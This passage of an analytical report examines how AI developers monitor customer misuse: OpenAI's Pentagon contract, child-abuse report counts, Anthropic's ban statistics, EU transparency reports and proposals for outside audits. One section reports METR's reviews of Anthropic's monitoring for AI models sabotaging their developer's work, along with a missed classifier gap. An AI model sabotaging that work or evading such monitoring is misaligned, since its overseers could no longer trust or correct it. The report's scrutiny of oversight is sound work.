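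OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model running on the device itself. This rules out a drone that carries its own copy of the model, but may not rule out one that receives targets by radio from a model in a data centre. A classifier might detect targeting data, but not whether an officer or a program approves each strike.

The contract's wording also leaves room for disagreement. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says later changes to those rules will not loosen the contract, and the weapons clause does cite a directive by its date, January 2023. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies, and the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence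 agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. These changes improved the contract, but the ban covers surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", and a log of prompts may not show what someone intended.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. OpenAI says that it keeps full control over its filters. These positions conflict if a filter blocks something that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI has not explained whose decision would stand in that case, how many cleared staff it has, or whether they can see all the flags. Those staff presumably could not tell the public about a breach if the details were classified.

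### When a state refuses inspection

The three suppliers had very different views of what their military customers were doing. OpenAI's column relies on its own description.

| | Microsoft in Israel | Anthropic at the Pentagon | OpenAI at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier could examine | Its own business records, including storage use | No prompts or risk scores | What its classifiers and cleared staff can see |
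| What it could do about a breach | Disable services | Enforce its contract, if it learned of the breach | Change its filters or end the contract |
| How the public might find out | Leaks and the company's statements | Leaks or court cases | Leaks or court cases |

OpenAI's arrangement is the strongest as written, because someone outside the Pentagon's chain of command can look at how the military uses the model. Microsoft's is the only one with a known result. The Israeli case also suggests an easier check for some other state customers. A supplier that runs the service can compare what the customer said it wanted with how much it uses, where and when, without reading the customer's data. This could reveal a huge archive of recordings, but probably not a short request to pick a target.

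A supplier must also be able to survive a dispute with its customer. Microsoft could afford to lose some of its business with Israel's defense ministry. An American developer that confronts the Pentagon is confronting its own government, which can also put pressure on the developer's other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In February Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. If he had done so, Anthropic could not have ended the dispute by giving up the Pentagon's business.

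## Outside checks on developers' monitoring

American law requires AI developers to report one major kind of misuse, the sexual abuse of children. For most other misuse, outsiders depend on the figures developers publish and on the few reviewers developers give access to. Newer rules in California and the EU require reports of serious incidents, but they barely apply to everyday decisions to flag, ban or ignore a user.

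### Compulsory reports of child sexual abuse

An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. A very large service that knowingly fails to report it can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The report may include the material itself and details of the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the police. The law does not require the service to search for such material.

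OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, 69% more than in the same months of 2025. It sent 947 in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

Abuse on ChatGPT is unlikely to have grown 130-fold in two years. If 10,000 users upload such images in a year and the developer's systems catch 10% of those users, the developer files 1,000 reports. If better systems catch 60% the next year, reports rise to 6,000 even though the amount of abuse has not changed. Reports also rise when a service gains users or starts to accept images.

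The total is also not a count of offenders or victims, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image. It sends supplementary reports when it has more information about the worst cases. It reports requests for such material as well as uploads, so a user could add to the total even if ChatGPT refused the request.

Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much the detection method matters. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 items to NCMEC for the first half of 2025. It then described using only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of known abuse images. It later added classifiers that can recognise abuse images not in the database, and Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 items for the second half of the year.

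Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic (2026) sent between January and June 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, the older method, and 2,018 from the classifier for new images. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. (These categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.) Most of the increase must therefore have a cause other than the classifiers, such as more users, a larger database or checks on more of the traffic. Anthropic also switched from counting items to counting reports, so its figures are not quite comparable over time.

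A rising total of reports is at least evidence that a company is looking for misuse. A low total, like any other low figure for misuse, could mean either that there is little misuse or that the company is missing it. The duty to report does not settle which, since it applies only to what the company has found.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has no such duty to publish its figures on banned accounts, but it does so every six months. In the table below, the row for the earliest period comes from Anthropic (2025), and the last column is calculated from the others.

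| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In early 2026 the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. These figures could mean that Anthropic started banning people more carelessly, or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

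Anthropic also doesn't break down the 11.4 million bans by reason. The bans cover breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries as well as its usage policy. Each of a spammer's thousand automated accounts counts as one ban, as does the account of a person seeking help with a nerve agent, so the total is not a count of cases of dangerous use.

The number of wrongful bans is very uncertain. If Anthropic was right to overturn the 42,000 bans, that is roughly the minimum. If the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But the 42,000 leaves out innocent users who gave up or opened an account with another company, and any whose valid appeals were rejected.

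Anthropic could get a much better estimate by re-examining a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. Suppose reviewers who had no part in the original decisions checked 1,000 bans and found 50 mistakes. The error rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, which would mean that roughly 420,000 to 720,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrongful. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the result if Anthropic did not choose the reviewers.

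Even a perfect count of wrongful bans would not include anyone whom the company failed to ban. Nobody appeals against having been overlooked.

### What the EU makes developers publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, requires more than these voluntary figures. It requires services to report regularly on how they moderate content, including the number of complaints and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools.

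OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. The letter gives no error rates or complaint counts, and refers readers to spreadsheets for the data. It says that people oversee the automated systems and that users can challenge "certain" decisions through an internal complaints process.

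Readers who don't have the letter could misread the spreadsheets. OpenAI records warnings under "suspensions", so a high figure there does not necessarily mean that it suspended many people. If it removes an item and closes the account, it counts two actions.

The response times need similar care. For some categories, OpenAI gives the median of the subcategories' median times, without adjusting for how many reports each subcategory contains. If one subcategory had 10,000 reports with a median of one hour, and another had ten reports with a median of 99 hours, the combined figure would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI had dealt with at least half of all the reports in about an hour.

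Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers subject to the law. Anthropic complained that the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude. The complaint is partly fair, because the EU designed the law mainly for services where people post things for others to see, and most chatbot conversations have only one human reader.

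Accuracy figures can also hide the errors that matter most. If a classifier checks a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and flags none, it is 99.99% accurate but has missed every dangerous conversation. A helpful report would give separate rates for harmless conversations flagged and harmful ones missed, and explain how the company found the misses.

### Government requests as a test of detection

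OpenAI publishes figures on government requests for users' data. Between July and December 2025, it received 224 requests for information such as names and payment details, and disclosed data in response to 146 of them. It received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases, affecting 84 accounts. It received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It reported between 0 and 249 American national-security requests, because the government allows it to publish only a range.

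Over the next six months, requests for basic account information rose sharply to 620, and requests for content almost doubled. The most likely reason is that more investigators have thought to ask what a suspect told ChatGPT. The figures give users some idea of how often the police obtain conversations, but they do not show whether OpenAI's monitoring works.

Police requests could, however, be the start of a useful test. When the police ask for the account of someone suspected of a violent crime, OpenAI could check whether its systems had flagged that account beforehand. If a year's requests concerned 60 people later convicted of violence, and 40 of them had written something that should have led to a flag, OpenAI could publish how many of the 40 it had flagged. The sample would be small, and biased towards suspects whose use of ChatGPT the police already knew about. But someone outside the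 company would have chosen the cases, unlike those in a misuse report.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

A reviewer with access to internal records can find things that published totals would not reveal. The best-documented examples are reviews of Anthropic by METR, the non-profit that also took part in the Clio pilot. These reviews concern misbehaviour by AI models, such as sabotaging their developer's work, rather than misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the relevant monitoring, which includes automated checks on how its models behave inside the company and reviews of changes to its code.

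Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

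This shows that a company can publish a long and apparently frank report that still leaves readers with too good an impression. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for withholding the examples, but the effect on readers was the same. Its monitoring of customers is a separate system, so this isn't evidence that that monitoring is weak.

The public has learned of one failure in how developers monitor customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but nobody outside the company could have noticed the gap. When only the company has the logs, its mistakes can go undiscovered for a long time.

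METR's access has grown since its earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw internal documents, received written answers and interviewed staff. In a later review, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public report and asked more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic and colleagues had less information, because they worked only from the internal risk report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

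The terms were better in November for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. This is a sensible compromise, because readers at least learn when a conclusion rests on something they cannot see. But redactions still kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

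Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that customer data is among the few things the evaluators cannot see. They may be able to examine how a classifier works and how it performed in tests, but they presumably cannot read a conversation that Anthropic's staff decided not to report to the police and judge whether that decision was reasonable. The restriction protects users, but it leaves the decisions with the most serious consequences for them largely unchecked.

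A reviewer of user monitoring would therefore need somewhat different access. It would have to choose its own sample of cases, including flags that staff dismissed, instead of reading examples the company picked. It would also need to question the people who made the decisions and know which customers and products are not monitored. The right to say publicly that something is missing would matter too, because a company would most want to redact the most embarrassing cases.

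Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account even on its own subject. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but developers give it access and let it use their models for free.

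The objection about authority seems the strongest, because Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. METR has published uncomfortable findings, which suggests that friendly ties have not kept it quiet. Staffing is also a problem. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a company of this kind. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

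### What the law covers now

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency-services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Harm from misuse counts only if it is catastrophic. Broadly, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must have one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

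The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified, both because of its cause and because it had fewer victims. SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns, but the protected concerns are mostly about catastrophic dangers, so it might not have helped an OpenAI investigator who wanted to speak publicly about one violent user. The law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include exaggerating how well their filters block requests for weapons.

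The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, a signatory that learns its model may have directly or indirectly led to a death should send regulators a first report within ten days. The code also asks signatories to keep watching for risks after they release a model.

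Both systems deal mainly with harm that has already happened. If a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge took place in Ireland, the code might require the developer to tell regulators about it soon afterwards, but it would not have required the developer to tell the police about the flagged account months earlier. Neither system would normally detect a wrongful ban or a reviewer who reads chats out of curiosity.

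The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can investigate developers' monitoring if it involves unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including material on safeguards and privacy policies. With a subpoena, the FTC can obtain emails that a company would not voluntarily show a reviewer. If a developer promised users more privacy than it gave them, or promised customers better safeguards than it had, the FTC could act. But it has no general standard for how well a developer must monitor its users, and it may close an investigation without publishing its findings.

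Members of Congress have made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which has become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could check how the companies monitor users if the final law gave them access to that monitoring, but the proposals focus on what the models can do.

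Anthropic has tried to influence both state and federal rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. Thezvi also criticised a federal bill drafted by Anthropic because it would have overridden much state law. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite that wording. Depending on the new wording, a federal law could add to the checks in SB 53 or replace some of them.

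### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that developers can currently withhold the evidence needed to judge them, such as the warning about Van Rootselaar that OpenAI dismissed. An auditor with a legal right of access could have sampled such warnings in the autumn of 2025. The auditor might have missed her case or agreed with OpenAI's decision, but the company would have had to defend its threshold while there was still time to change it.

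Cost is a weak objection to a narrow audit. If re-examining a ban takes 15 minutes, a sample of 1,000 takes 250 hours, or about seven weeks' work for one person. Preparing the records and checking the hardest cases would take more time, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford it. Cost is a bigger problem for small developers and for audits that try to cover everything. A law could exempt services below a certain size.

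Secrecy is a more serious concern, because every additional person who knows how the classifiers work could leak the details to people trying to evade them. But as with misuse reports, basic statistics would reveal little. For information beyond basic statistics, METR's right to say whether redactions mattered is a good model.

The hardest objection to answer is that auditing how a company handles private conversations may require more people to read them. An audit could also reduce privacy if developers had to keep text longer for the auditor to inspect. For customers with zero data retention, there may be no text to inspect. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text is stored in the customer's own account, so an auditor of Anthropic would also need the customer to grant access.

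Auditors can do some of their work without reading users' messages. To estimate how much misuse the monitoring misses, they could open ordinary-looking accounts and write invented conversations that should be flagged. If the developer caught 170 of 200 (85%), the true rate for conversations of that kind would probably be between 80% and 90%. The developer must not be able to recognise the accounts, and somebody must make sure that invented threats aren't reported to the police. Real offenders may also disguise themselves in ways the auditors didn't think of. Still, this would give a better estimate of missed misuse than anything developers now publish.

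Software can let outside researchers study a company's data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one such system from the non-profit OpenMined. An outside researcher writes a program using mock data, the company approves it, and the program runs on the real data. The researcher receives only the result. In a trial with Dailymotion, a French video service, researchers used this method to test whether its recommendations disproportionately favoured sexually suggestive videos, and found that they did not.

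A similar program could check how many flags a developer's staff dismissed, how long flags waited for review, and whether users writing in some languages were banned more often. It could not judge whether a particular message was a threat or a scene from a novel, so a person would have to read a small sample of messages, preferably with names removed and under a legal duty of secrecy.

OpenMined also ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The model and the test questions went into sealed hardware, which produced proof that it had run only the program both sides had approved. The test took less than two hours, but it used public questions and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved, but that the method still needs a lot of engineering before it works on the largest models.

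In both trials the company could refuse a question, so Beers and Toner want legislation that would require companies to accept important research they would prefer to decline. Who can demand answers also matters. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and a government willing to do that could use audits to harass a developer or get at its users' conversations. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving access to an independent body and forbidding it to pass conversations to other agencies.

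An auditor would also need to know that the records were complete. A developer could delete the logs of an embarrassing decision before the program ran, and the program's results would then be accurate only for the remaining data. Beers and Toner expect future versions of the system to include ways to prevent this.
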